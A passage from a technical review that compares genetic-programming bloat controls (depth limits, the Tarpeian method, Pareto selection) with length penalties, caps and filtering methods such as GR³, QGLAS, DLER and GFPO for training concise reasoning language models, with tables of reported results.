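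The broken ordering may have done so little damage because it soon stopped mattering. Average length quickly fell below the training limit of 5,000 tokens, and once most correct answers are within 2,000 tokens of the shortest, they outscore any wrong answer again. DRPO had the better balance of accuracy and length in its own tests, which covered several released models, including ShorterBetter's.

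### Rewards with few ties

Correct-only penalties require a clear distinction between success and failure, which many tasks lack. When a model writes a story or gives advice, another model usually grades the response, and the grade can be any number in a range. Two responses rarely get exactly the same grade, so a strict tie-break would almost never apply, which is also why it fails in symbolic regression. Some graded rewards still produce ties. A reward equal to the fraction of ten software tests that a program passes has only eleven possible values, so any group of twelve programs contains at least two with the same reward.

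Most penalties for language models are not strict tie-breaks, however. They mix length into the reward before the trainer calculates advantages, and with graded rewards they run into the opposite trouble. Differences in quality are small, so length easily overrides them. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this happens. They took the multiplicative penalty of Li, Lou and colleagues, known as GR³, with a coefficient of 0.3, and applied it to stored groups of responses. They then counted how often the penalty changed the sign of an advantage. To see the effect of grading, they repeated the count on the same responses after turning the grades into ones and zeros in four different ways:

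| Source of the grades | Reversals with graded rewards | Reversals with rewards of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Language model with a list of criteria | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Language model giving an overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Graded rewards made reversals almost 40 times as common. The comparison isolates the effect of the grades, but it uses fixed responses and a single penalty, so it does not predict how often reversals would occur during training on mathematics problems.

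Their own method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), calculates advantages from quality alone and adds a bonus for brevity afterwards:

$$\tilde{A}_i=A_i+\lambda h_i$$

The factor h is above zero only if a response has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average response with a positive advantage. Longer responses are not penalized, and poor responses get no bonus for being short, so the bonus never changes the sign of an advantage. Its strength, λ, grows with the spread of quality in the group and shrinks when the good responses differ clearly from one another.

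Consider four responses to a writing prompt. For this example, a response earns the full bonus if it is at least 50% shorter than the reference length, and the other settings are those of the main experiment. The advantages are simply differences from the mean:

| Tokens | Quality | From quality alone | With GR³ | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.70 | +0.080 | +0.022 | +0.080 |
| 800 | 0.68 | +0.060 | +0.059 | +0.088 |
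| 600 | 0.60 | −0.020 | +0.022 | −0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | −0.120 | −0.103 | −0.120 |

GR³ reinforces the 600-token response, whose quality is below average, exactly as strongly as the best response in the group, while QGLAS still discourages it. QGLAS moves the 800-token response ahead of the 1,200-token one because their quality is nearly the same. If the longer response had a quality of 0.80, it would stay well ahead, at about +0.155 against +0.075. In effect, QGLAS treats small differences in quality as near-ties, as bucketing does. Among the pairs of good responses with the widest quality gaps, fewer than 1% changed places.

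Weng and colleagues trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts and tested them on instruction following, difficult dialogue and creative writing. They tuned each method to cut length by about 30%. GRLC, the other method they compared, comes from NVIDIA and also adjusts the reward for length:

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.46 | 3,792 | 42.95 | 6,571 |
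| Quality reward only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 60.30 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.14 | 2,877 | 54.80 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 60.03 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept nearly all of the gain from training while using a third fewer tokens, whereas the other two lost roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. On both models, QGLAS scored about one point lower than quality-only training on instruction following and dialogue, but higher creative writing scores offset these losses in the average. The Qwen figures average three training runs per method, but the GLM figures come from one.

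The team also tested whether the sign reversals themselves caused the loss of quality. They retrained Qwen3-4B with GR³ and cancelled every update whose sign the penalty had reversed. This raised the share of the quality gain that survived from 75.5% to 86.8%, at almost the same length. QGLAS kept 102.0%, so the reversals account for somewhat less than half of the difference between the two methods. A version of QGLAS with a constant λ, which never reverses a sign either, kept only 82.0%.

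Graded rewards therefore weaken these methods, but not in quite the same way that continuous fitness weakened lexicographic pressure. In symbolic regression, tiny differences in fitness override size, so programs keep growing. In the GR³ measurements, length overrides small differences in quality, so the model learns from the wrong responses. A rule that handles both cases needs a threshold below which differences don't count, and QGLAS estimates this threshold separately for each group. However, the team still had to choose the strength of its bonus by sweeping over several values, so the method loses the main convenience of the original lexicographic rule, which has no strength to tune.

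## Length limits and random rejection of long outputs

Developers can also control length without penalizing it. They can reject outputs over a set limit, or discard some of the longer outputs and learn only from the rest.

### Depth limits and threshold penalties

GP systems have traditionally limited the depth of a program's tree, most often to 17 levels. If crossover produces a child that is too deep, the system discards it and usually copies one parent into the next generation instead.

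A depth limit controls tree size only loosely. If every function takes two arguments and the root counts as the first level, a tree with 17 levels can have from 33 to 131,071 nodes. A 17-level limit therefore excludes an 18-level tree with 35 nodes but allows a full 17-level tree over 3,700 times as large.

Replacing an oversized child with a copy of its parent can fill the population with programs just below the limit. Programs close to the limit have more children that exceed it, so the system copies them unaltered more often. Crossover often makes a program worse, so an exact copy of a good parent is relatively safe. Giving the oversized child the worst possible fitness avoids this buildup.

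A softer control is a penalty that starts above a threshold. Where lower scores are better, it can take the form

$$g=f+y\,\max(0,\ s-T)$$

where f is the program's error, s its size in nodes, T the threshold and y the price per node. With T at 50 and y at 0.1, a 40-node program pays nothing and a 70-node program pays 2. The larger program can still win if its error is lower by more than 2. LACONIC's charge for tokens over the budget has the same shape.

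Programs below the threshold T compete on fitness alone, so nothing stops them from growing until they reach it. The user therefore has to guess how large a solution needs to be. Setting T too low penalizes the solution itself, and setting it far too high leaves most of the bloat unpenalized.

### The Tarpeian method

The Tarpeian method, which dates from 2003, uses the population's current average size as the threshold and punishes only a random share of the programs above it. Its name refers to the Tarpeian Rock in ancient Rome, from which executioners threw condemned criminals. In each generation the system takes three steps:

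1. Calculate the average program size.
2. Give each new program above that size the worst possible fitness with probability W, without running it.
3. Evaluate all the other programs as usual.

Running programs is usually the part of GP that takes the most computing time, and large programs take the longest to run. Suppose a population has 500 programs of 30 nodes and 500 of 90 nodes, so the average is 60. With W at 0.3, the system rejects about 150 of the larger programs. These make up 15% of the population, but rejecting them saves 22.5% of the work because they contain 13,500 of the 60,000 nodes.

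The rejections also reduce the average size. If all the programs are equally fit and each tournament draws two of them, selection picks a large program 42.5% of the time instead of 50%. The expected average size in the next generation is then 55.5 nodes.

The method saves work by rejecting programs before evaluating them, so it also discards some good ones. Suppose three children in one generation carry the same important improvement and all three are larger than average. The chance of losing all three is 2.7% when W is 0.3 and 73% when W is 0.9.

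In Luke and Panait's comparison, a W of 0.3 worked on all four problems, while high values harmed fitness. Adding a depth limit nearly always helped. One likely reason is that the Tarpeian threshold depends on the population's average size, so it rises if the whole population grows, whereas a depth limit is fixed.

A fixed W has the same weakness as a fixed length penalty, because the pressure to grow changes during a run. In 2010 Poli modified the method so that the system adjusts its parameters during the run. The average size then either stays at a chosen value, such as its initial one, or follows a schedule the user chooses.

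A simplified derivation (not Poli's own) shows how this can work. Under fitness-proportional selection, suppose that rejected programs get a fitness of zero. The expected average size then stays at μ when

$$W=\frac{\sum_i(\ell_i-\mu)f_i}{\sum_{\ell_i>\mu}(\ell_i-\mu)f_i}$$

where ℓ is a program's size and f its fitness, with higher fitness better. The numerator is the number of programs times the covariance between size and fitness. For the five programs of 10 to 50 nodes in the covariant example, W is 70/410, or about 0.17. If fitness depended less on size, W would be lower and fewer good programs would die.

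The formula requires the fitness of programs that the method is meant to avoid running, so the system would have to estimate it, for example from the previous generation. In this version, W also can't stop a population from shrinking, because the formula gives a negative probability when smaller programs are fitter.

### Cutting responses off at a cap

The simplest length limit for a language model is truncation, in which the trainer stops every response at a maximum length and gives zero reward to any unfinished one. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) defines the reward as R(x, y) if the response is within the limit and zero otherwise, where R(x, y) is the ordinary score for response y to prompt x. The model is not given the limit, unlike in methods that state a budget in the prompt.

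Like the Tarpeian method, truncation saves computation, because the trainer never generates the rest of a long response. With a per-token penalty, the trainer must generate the full response before calculating its score.

A length limit can't distinguish long reasoning from bad reasoning. In the hard problem with eight answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the four longest answers are correct. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, the correct answers of 5,000 and 6,000 tokens each get an advantage of +1.73, while the two longer correct answers get −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

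*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, argues that such rewards add noise because they can penalise sound reasoning merely for its length. It describes two remedies. Overlong filtering masks truncated responses so they don't affect the update. Soft overlong punishment replaces the abrupt penalty with one that rises with length across an interval. If the interval covers the last 2,000 tokens before a cap of 8,000 and the punishment rises evenly, a 7,000-token response gets half of the full punishment and a 6,000-token response gets none.

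Masking and soft punishment have opposite effects on length. Masking avoids penalizing a sound but unfinished answer, but it also removes any penalty for rambling past the cap. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both on Countdown, a number puzzle, with a 3-billion-parameter model and a punishment interval of 2,048 tokens. Masking produced the longest responses and soft punishment the shortest, and neither was effective. The paper suggests that soft punishment limited exploration. The test covered only one task and one model size, but it shows why a trainer can't treat masking as a length control.

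The effect of a length cap depends on how often responses reach it. Nohara and colleagues chose their 16,000-token cap so that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded it at the start of training. Such a cap mainly guards against runaway responses, and one meant to shorten ordinary responses has to cut off many more of them.

### Tightening the cap in stages

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fairly generous cap of 4,096 tokens per response, then lowers it to 3,072 and 2,048 in later rounds of reinforcement learning. Any response still unfinished at the cap earns zero reward. Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced.

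Lowering the cap in stages addresses the lack of reward under a tight cap. A model that typically writes 5,000 tokens would rarely finish within 2,048, so it would have few successes to learn from. After a round at 4,096 and another at 3,072, many more of its responses should fit.

On AIME 2024, ThinkPrune halved the reasoning length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a 2% drop in performance, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. Hou and colleagues observed that the pruned models skipped unnecessary steps but kept the core of the reasoning. The developer still has to lower the cap by hand and decide when to stop.

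### DLER's case for plain truncation

NVIDIA researchers argue in *DLER* that a single fixed length cap is enough if the trainer corrects three faults in the optimisation. They trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per problem and capping each rollout at 4,000 tokens.

The first fault is noise in the advantages. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's advantages had an average variance of 0.29 with a cap of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a cap of 4,000. When the advantages were divided by each group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses became shorter. When they were divided by the whole batch's standard deviation instead, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and was around 3% higher at a similar length.

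The second problem is a loss of variety in the model's outputs. GRPO clips only about 1% of tokens, which removes them from the update, but many of them are words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper clipping threshold keeps these tokens in the update, so the model continues to explore.

The third is a shortage of useful prompts. At the start of training, nearly half of the prompts had no rewarded response, mostly because all 16 responses exceeded the cap. Later, all 16 responses were correct for close to 40% of prompts. Without a correction, average length levelled off at around 2,000 tokens, half the cap. DLER discards both kinds of prompt and samples replacements. With this correction, length fell quickly and later rose again towards the cap.

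The researchers attribute the early plateau to overfitting on easy prompts that the model can answer briefly. This can't fully explain it, because prompts whose 16 rewards are all equal put no direct pressure on length. Replacing those prompts puts more informative ones into each update, which may be what helped.

The results below come from tests that allowed 32,000 tokens per response. Token counts are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

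| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 84.3% | 29.8% | 44.1% | 10,499 |
| 1.5B, DLER | 87.0% | 34.4% | 48.3% | 2,466 |
| 7B, original | 93.6% | 55.4% | 58.2% | 7,747 |
| 7B, DLER | 94.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 2,405 |
| Nemotron 8B, original | 95.4% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 5,996 |
| Nemotron 8B, DLER | 95.0% | 63.5% | 65.6% | 2,735 |

After training, the first two models produced shorter outputs and were more accurate. However, the table compares each trained model only with its starting point, not with the same recipe run without a cap, so part of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training on mathematics.

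A better test of the claim holds the penalty constant and changes the optimiser. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LASER's length reward and their own training recipe. The resulting model was more accurate than LASER's released models, at a shorter or similar length. They also used their recipe with truncation, a cosine-shaped penalty and the L1-Max length reward. Each penalty gave a different balance between accuracy and length, and none was best on both. Truncation took the least compute to train. These results are good evidence that poor optimisation caused some of the accuracy losses that others attributed to crude penalties.

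The Nemotron model is the exception. It was already strong, and it lost almost three points on AIME even with a looser cap of 6,000 tokens. The researchers attribute the loss to the public training problems, which may be too easy for it. They recovered the loss by merging the trained model with the original: they took the largest 25% of the weight changes, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original weights. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and used 3,237 tokens on average, more than the trained model but still fewer than the original.

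A single cap also sets the same limit for easy and hard problems. In a further 150 steps, the researchers lowered the cap to 2,000 tokens for problems that the model solved at least half the time and kept 4,000 for the rest. This shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by another 15% and left its AIME accuracy unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became about 10% shorter, but its AIME accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

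### Soft budgets in released models

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, report how different thresholds affected a family of open-weight models. The models choose among given options and attach a probability to each. The AutoThink versions answer directly when they are confident and write a reasoning trace when they are not. For a trace of n tokens, the reward is

$$r=\Delta S-0.0001\,\max(0,\ n-B)$$

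where ΔS is the improvement in the quality of the probabilities after reasoning and B is the soft budget. This is a threshold penalty like the one in GP. The trainer does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the price keeps its intended strength.

The team trained the 4-billion-parameter model with several budgets and tested it with a hard limit of 4,096 tokens. The first three columns of results come from 2,986 held-out examples similar to the training data. The last comes from DecisionPivot, the team's own benchmark of pairs of cases that differ in one crucial detail. A model must get both cases right to score:

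| Training | Mean tokens | Traces finished | Accuracy | DecisionPivot pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 89.5% | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| Budget 512 | 511 | 99.7% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Budget 2,048 | 677 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget 3,072 | 722 | 99.3% | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 91.6% | 74.5% | 61.7% |

Even the smallest budget seems not to have lowered scores on the held-out examples, but it lowered them by 7.5 points on DecisionPivot, where traces averaged about 2,100 tokens before reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only on material like the training data would have missed this drop.

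The budget affects both where the penalty starts and how large it gets. A trace that reaches 4,096 tokens loses 0.36 with a budget of 512 but 0.10 with a budget of 3,072. Some of the harm at 512 may therefore come from the heavier penalty on the longest traces.

The losses were largest on long computations. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy on DecisionPivot rose 2.5 points for items whose traces had been shorter than 512 tokens and fell 5.9 points for those whose traces had been between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens. The larger budget reduced that loss to 4.2 points. Zhuang and colleagues used 3,072 for all the AutoThink models they released.

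Their 9-billion-parameter model, by contrast, finished only 45.9% of its traces on the held-out examples before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning with the 3,072-token budget, it finished 93.9%, and mean length fell from 2,494 to 868 tokens. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the DecisionPivot items where it had previously failed to finish. A length penalty can improve a model's answers when the model would otherwise keep generating text until it hits the limit.

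### Training only on the shortest responses

Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) discards long responses instead of penalising them. The trainer samples a larger group than usual, keeps the shortest responses and calculates advantages among those alone. The rest get an advantage of zero.

Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft developed the method in *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) after a model's responses grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps of GRPO. The reward already included a length penalty for correct answers, but it was too weak to stop this growth. They also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty. In 72% of the AIME 2025 questions with both right and wrong answers, longer responses were more likely to be wrong.

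They trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps of 64 mathematics problems each. The averages over five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks were:

| Training | Responses kept | Accuracy | Tokens | GRPO's growth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.2% | 9,500 | – |
| GRPO | 8 of 8 | 72.1% | 13,000 | 0% |
| GFPO | 6 of 8 | 72.7% | 12,900 | 5% |
| GFPO | 8 of 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 30% |
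| GFPO | 4 of 16 | 72.0% | 11,500 | 44% |
| GFPO | 4 of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58% |
| GFPO, reward per token | 8 of 16 | 71.7% | 10,200 | 80% |

The last column, which Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise, shows the saving as a share of the length GRPO had added, not of the whole response. Keeping 4 of 24 removed 58% of that added length but made responses only about 15% shorter than GRPO's.

Keeping the shortest six of eight rollouts had almost no effect, so the filter needs a larger group to choose from. With 24 rollouts instead of 8, and responses about 15% shorter, the trainer generates roughly two and a half times as many tokens per problem. The shorter responses save enough compute to make up for the extra training only if people use the model enough.

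The team found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO. But on AIME 2025, every version of GFPO scored lower than GRPO (68.5% to 70.8%, compared with 72.4%). AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a significance test could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

The version in the table's last row keeps the responses with the most reward per token. Wrong answers can have negative rewards. A reward of −1 is −0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens but −0.0001 over 10,000, so the longer wrong answer ranks higher. The filter therefore keeps some long wrong answers for training, where they get negative advantages and the update discourages them. Keeping only the shortest responses provides no such signal against long wrong answers.

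### Why GFPO can fail

Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce GFPO's effect. They kept the 8 shortest of 16 responses while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Both models' responses grew longer than under DAPO with no length control, especially late in training. GFPO at first appeared to shorten responses only because the team's software measured average length after the filter had removed the long ones.

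They hypothesize that the filter keeps long wrong answers out of training, so the model never learns to avoid them. *QLPO* (2026) also reports growth under GFPO and proposes a further mechanism, in which longer responses have more influence because the loss gives every token equal weight. Suppose the filter keeps two correct answers of 500 tokens, with advantages of +1, and two wrong ones of 1,000 tokens, with advantages of −1. The average advantage per token is −0.33. On balance, the update discourages the kind of short responses that the filter selected, so the model drifts away from them.

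The failed reproduction does not refute the original result, because the two setups differed. Shrivastava and colleagues used a much larger model, a length penalty in the reward, and a KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing too much in one update. They say the shortest-response version relies on the KL penalty to make late tokens less likely. Nohara and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and their baseline had no length penalty. GFPO may therefore work only with other restraints on length.

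A filter can also remove all the correct answers. In the hard problem with eight answers, keeping the four shortest would leave only wrong ones, and the model would learn nothing. QLPO avoids this by preserving the balance of right and wrong answers and changing the weights only within each class. *BPPO* (2026) keeps only the shortest correct and the shortest incorrect response. It also concentrates the update on the opening part of each response to avoid reinforcing redundant endings. In one comparison with groups of 16, BPPO shortened responses by 50.6%. It also ignores long wrong answers, so leaving them out can't be enough on its own to make responses grow.

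### Random rejection and filtering by length compared

GFPO and the Tarpeian method both reject long outputs, but the effects differ. A GP program that isn't selected as a parent leaves no descendants, so rejection directly reduces the number of large programs. GFPO gives a rejected response an advantage of zero, so that response doesn't change the model's weights. The model remains about as likely to write a similar response next time, unless training on the other responses changes that.

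A GP system can measure a program's size before running it, but a trainer usually has to use compute generating a response to find out how long it is.

The Tarpeian method gives every large program a chance. With W at 0.3, 70% of them compete on raw fitness, so an excellent one can still spread. GFPO always excludes the longest responses, however good they are. *GPDPO* (2026) shows that a filter can discard correct responses, although the filter it studies removes responses whose separate rewards conflict, not simply long ones. In training a model to call software tools, 23% of the 35,937 responses removed under two rewards matched the correct calls exactly, as did 27% of the 58,689 removed under three.

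A closer equivalent of the Tarpeian method for language models would randomly stop 30% of the rollouts that pass the average length and give them zero reward. This would save tokens and directly discourage long responses. A correct answer of above-average length would keep its full reward 70% of the time, so on average the rule would act like a 30% penalty on that reward, but with more noise.

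## Treating quality and length as separate objectives

A GP system can also keep a range of programs, from small and crude to large and accurate, so that the user can choose the trade-off between quality and size after the run.

To build this range, the system compares programs by dominance. One program dominates another if it is at least as good in both fitness and size and better in at least one of them. The programs that no other program dominates form the Pareto front. Six programs for the x² + x task show how this works:

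| Program | Nodes | Total error | Pareto layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| `(* x x)` | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| `(+ (* x x) x)` | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| `(+ x x)` | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| `(+ (* x x) (* 0 (+ x 9)))` | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| `(+ x 3)` | 3 | 12 | 3 |

`(* x x)` dominates the nine-node program, which has the same error but more nodes. It also dominates `(+ x x)`, which has the same number of nodes but a larger error. The three programs in layer 1 form the front, because each is more accurate than the one above it but also larger. To find the later layers, the system removes the front, finds the front of the programs that remain, and repeats until none are left.

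Like the lexicographic rule, dominance needs no coefficient and does not depend on the units of error. But it ranks `x`, which is useless as a solution, equal to the exact answer.

### Why populations fill with tiny programs

Suppose each tournament draws two of the six programs, with repeats allowed, and selects the one in the earlier layer, breaking ties at random. `x` then becomes a parent 25% of the time, and the average parent has 3.7 nodes. Selecting on error alone changes these figures to under 3% and 4.9 nodes.

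Tiny programs are also hard to displace. Only another single-node program with a smaller error can dominate `x`. Copies of `x` do not dominate one another, so the front can contain any number of them.

Crossover then produces more single-node programs. If the first parent is a single node, the only possible cut replaces the whole program, so the child is the subtree taken from the second parent. Five of the nine nodes in the padded program are leaves, so crossing `x` with that program gives another single node more than half the time. Two single-node parents can have only single-node children, so a population made up entirely of single nodes cannot grow again through crossover.

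*The influence of mutation on population dynamics in multiobjective genetic programming* examines how a population can sometimes collapse to single-node trees when size is a second objective, using a parity problem and a range of machine-learning benchmarks. It describes the approach as usually very successful, but concludes that mutation is vital in preventing this collapse because mutation counterbalances the pressure towards small programs and preserves diversity. One reason is that mutation can replace a single node with a new subtree, which crossover between single nodes can't do.

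Selecting rollouts by dominance would have a similar flaw. In the hard problem with eight answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, only the four longest are correct, so the Pareto front consists of the 1,000-token wrong answer and the 5,000-token correct one. Reinforcing both equally would teach the model to give short wrong answers as much as correct ones.

### Keeping the population spread out

One remedy is to favour programs in thinly populated parts of the front. SPEA2, a general-purpose algorithm that Bleuler and colleagues applied to GP in 2001, stores the undominated programs in an archive of limited size. When there are too many to fit, it removes those with the closest neighbours, so a cluster of near-identical tiny programs loses most of its members. NSGA-II, another widely used algorithm, favours programs whose neighbours within the same layer are further away.

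Bleuler, Bader and Zitzler (2008), in *Reducing Bloat in GP with Multiple Objectives*, report that their Pareto-based approach outperformed four classical strategies for reducing bloat. They attribute this to greater diversity in the population. Based on their analysis, they rejected the explanation that small, inaccurate programs serve as building blocks for larger correct ones.

De Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, made diversity a separate objective. Ekart and Nemeth (2001), in *Selection based on the Pareto nondomination criterion for controlling code growth*, found that selection by dominance reduced code growth and processing time without a significant loss of accuracy.

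*Alternative Bloat Control Methods* (Panait and Luke, 2004) describes earlier results with this approach as mixed, mainly because undominated programs tend to cluster at the extremes of the Pareto front. It credits one method, which added a preference for diversity, with solving this problem.

Keeping a whole front also takes more work than finding one good program. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) reviews proofs for artificial problems simple enough to analyse exactly. In one such problem, MAJORITY, the leaves of a tree are positive or negative versions of n symbols. A symbol scores a point if its positive version appears at least once and at least as often as its negative version. The smallest tree with a score of k has k leaves, so the front runs from the empty tree to a tree with n leaves.

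An algorithm called SMO-GP keeps only undominated programs. At each step it mutates one of them, chosen at random, and adds the result unless an existing program dominates it. If T is the number of leaves in the starting tree, the expected number of steps to find the whole front is at most of the order of

$$nT+n^2\log n$$

A simpler algorithm that keeps one program and uses lexicographic parsimony pressure needs only about T + n log n steps to find the smallest perfect tree. The bound for the whole front is n times as large, but the front has n + 1 programs, so the bound per program is about the same. The extra steps are worthwhile if the user wants to see how much accuracy improves with each increase in size.

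In the proof, SMO-GP first reaches a small tree and then adds one symbol at a time. Small programs therefore lead to larger, better ones in this problem, unlike in the tests by Bleuler and colleagues. The task may explain the difference, since every extra symbol in MAJORITY adds its own point to the score.

### Biased multi-objective selection

Most users want an accurate program and have no interest in the smallest programs on the Pareto front. Panait and Luke therefore bias selection towards fitness. In each tournament, the system compares programs by fitness with probability F and by Pareto layer with probability 1 − F. It breaks ties by the other comparison, then at random.

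When F is 1, this is lexicographic parsimony pressure. If two programs are equally fit, the smaller one dominates the larger, so it always sits in an earlier layer and wins the tie. When F is 0, the layer decides first and fitness only breaks ties. For the six programs above, with two drawn per tournament, the chance of becoming a parent changes as follows:

| F | `x` | Nine-node program | Exact solution | Average size of parents |
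|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 4.7 |
| 0.95 | 3.6% | 19.2% | 30.6% | 4.7 |
| 0.7 | 7.8% | 17.8% | 30.6% | 4.5 |
| 0 | 19.4% | 13.9% | 30.6% | 4.1 |

The exact solution is the best program in both comparisons, so F does not affect it. Lowering F helps `x` and hurts the padded program.

Panait and Luke tested the method over 50 generations, always together with a depth limit. The problems were steering an artificial ant along a food trail, an 11-bit multiplexer, symbolic regression and five-bit parity. They counted a setting as an improvement on the depth limit alone if its programs were significantly smaller and their fitness was not significantly worse.

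In Luke and Panait's larger 2006 comparison, F = 0.95 worked on all four test problems, so comparing programs by Pareto layer one time in twenty was enough, presumably because a small advantage for smaller programs builds up over many generations. Tree size fell sharply as F dropped toward 0.7. F has no units, which makes it easier to reuse across problems than a penalty per node, but the user still has to set it.

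### "Pareto" in work on reasoning models

Papers on reasoning models also use the terms "Pareto front" and "Pareto improvement", but usually to compare finished models. Researchers train several models separately, each with its own method or penalty strength, and plot accuracy against average length. The front consists of the models that no other model on the plot dominates. Training itself does not use dominance, since each run uses a single reward and produces one point on the plot.

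Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, claim Pareto improvements of this kind. Their method, TokenProbe, measures how probable the model found each token compared with the average for the response. It treats stretches of unusually probable tokens as the core of the reasoning and discourages the other tokens once a correct response exceeds a length limit. One version does this through the KL penalty and the other through the advantages. Averages over four mathematics benchmarks were:

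| Model | Original | KL version | Advantage version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6B | 40.7%, 5,890 tokens | 42.3%, 2,023 tokens | 36.3%, 1,806 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 59.6%, 4,741 tokens | 56.1%, 1,698 tokens | 55.9%, 1,993 tokens |
| Qwen, 4B | 62.4%, 6,132 tokens | 61.0%, 1,886 tokens | 62.3%, 2,026 tokens |
| Phi, 4B | 59.6%, 5,515 tokens | 62.0%, 2,919 tokens | 62.6%, 2,992 tokens |
| Qwen, 8B | 61.9%, 6,252 tokens | 62.7%, 1,476 tokens | 68.3%, 2,313 tokens |

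Five of the ten trained models dominate their originals. The other five are shorter but less accurate, though in one case by only 0.1 points, so whether they are preferable depends on the user. Training DeepScaleR, for example, removes around 60% of its tokens but lowers its accuracy by about 3.5 points.

A model can also improve on average while losing accuracy on individual benchmarks. The KL version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model dominates the original on average, but it is less accurate on AIME 2025 (30.0% versus 33.3%) and slightly less accurate on MATH-500. The advantage version matches the original's accuracy on AIME 2025 and exceeds it on the other three benchmarks, while using fewer tokens on all four.

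### Points that a linear price misses

A fixed price per token can't reach every point on a front. Take three models with 60% accuracy at 1,000 tokens, 65% at 4,000 and 80% at 8,000. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. Now score each one as its accuracy minus λ points for every thousand tokens:

| λ | 1,000 tokens, 60% | 4,000 tokens, 65% | 8,000 tokens, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
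| 1 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 72.0 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| 4 | 56.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

The 4,000-token model beats the shorter one only if 65 − 4λ > 60 − λ, which means λ is below 1.67. It beats the longer one only if 65 − 4λ > 80 − 8λ, which means λ is above 3.75. No value of λ meets both conditions. As λ rises past 2.86, the best-scoring model changes from the longest to the shortest.

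On a plot, a straight line from the shortest model to the longest passes through 68.6% at 4,000 tokens. The middle model lies below this line, and a linear score can never select a point below such a line. The four LACONIC models that Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained with different budgets are a mild example of this. All four are on the front, but the models with budgets of 1,500 and 1,750 lie 0.7 and 1.0 points below the line between the other two. No linear score would therefore select either, though gaps this small may be due to chance.

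A missed point doesn't matter if the operator cares only about average cost. The operator can send four of every seven prompts, chosen at random, to the 1,000-token model and the rest to the 8,000-token one. This averages 4,000 tokens and 68.6% accuracy, better than the middle model. The missed point does matter if users cannot wait for 8,000-token answers, because the operator then can't use the mixture.

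The same reasoning applies during training. An ideal model that could represent any distribution over responses could write a short attempt some of the time and a long one the rest, so its front would have no dips. A linear length penalty could still make it switch abruptly between always writing short attempts and always writing long ones, because every mixture of the two scores equally at the critical penalty weight.

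GP researchers have used a different score to reach such points. *Parsimony Measures in Multi-objective Genetic Programming* compares NSGA-II with MOEA/D, an algorithm that splits the problem into many single-score problems, each with its own weights. Here MOEA/D uses Chebyshev scores instead of weighted sums. A Chebyshev score is a solution's largest shortfall from the best known value on any objective, after the shortfalls are scaled and weighted.

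For the three language models, the best values are 1,000 tokens and 80%. The middle model uses 3,000 more tokens than the shortest, out of a range of 7,000, which is a shortfall of 0.43. Its quality is 15 points below the best, out of a range of 20, which is a shortfall of 0.75. With equal weights of 0.5, its score is the larger weighted shortfall, 0.375. Each of the other two models has a full shortfall on one objective and scores 0.5. Lower is better, so the middle model has the best score.

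### Getting several trade-offs from one training effort

A direct equivalent of a GP front would be a population of language models that the trainer maintains throughout the search. This would take much more memory and compute than a population of small programs, because each model needs its own weights and training. Some methods, such as QGLAS, treat quality and length as separate objectives within a single run, but they still end with one model and one balance between the two.

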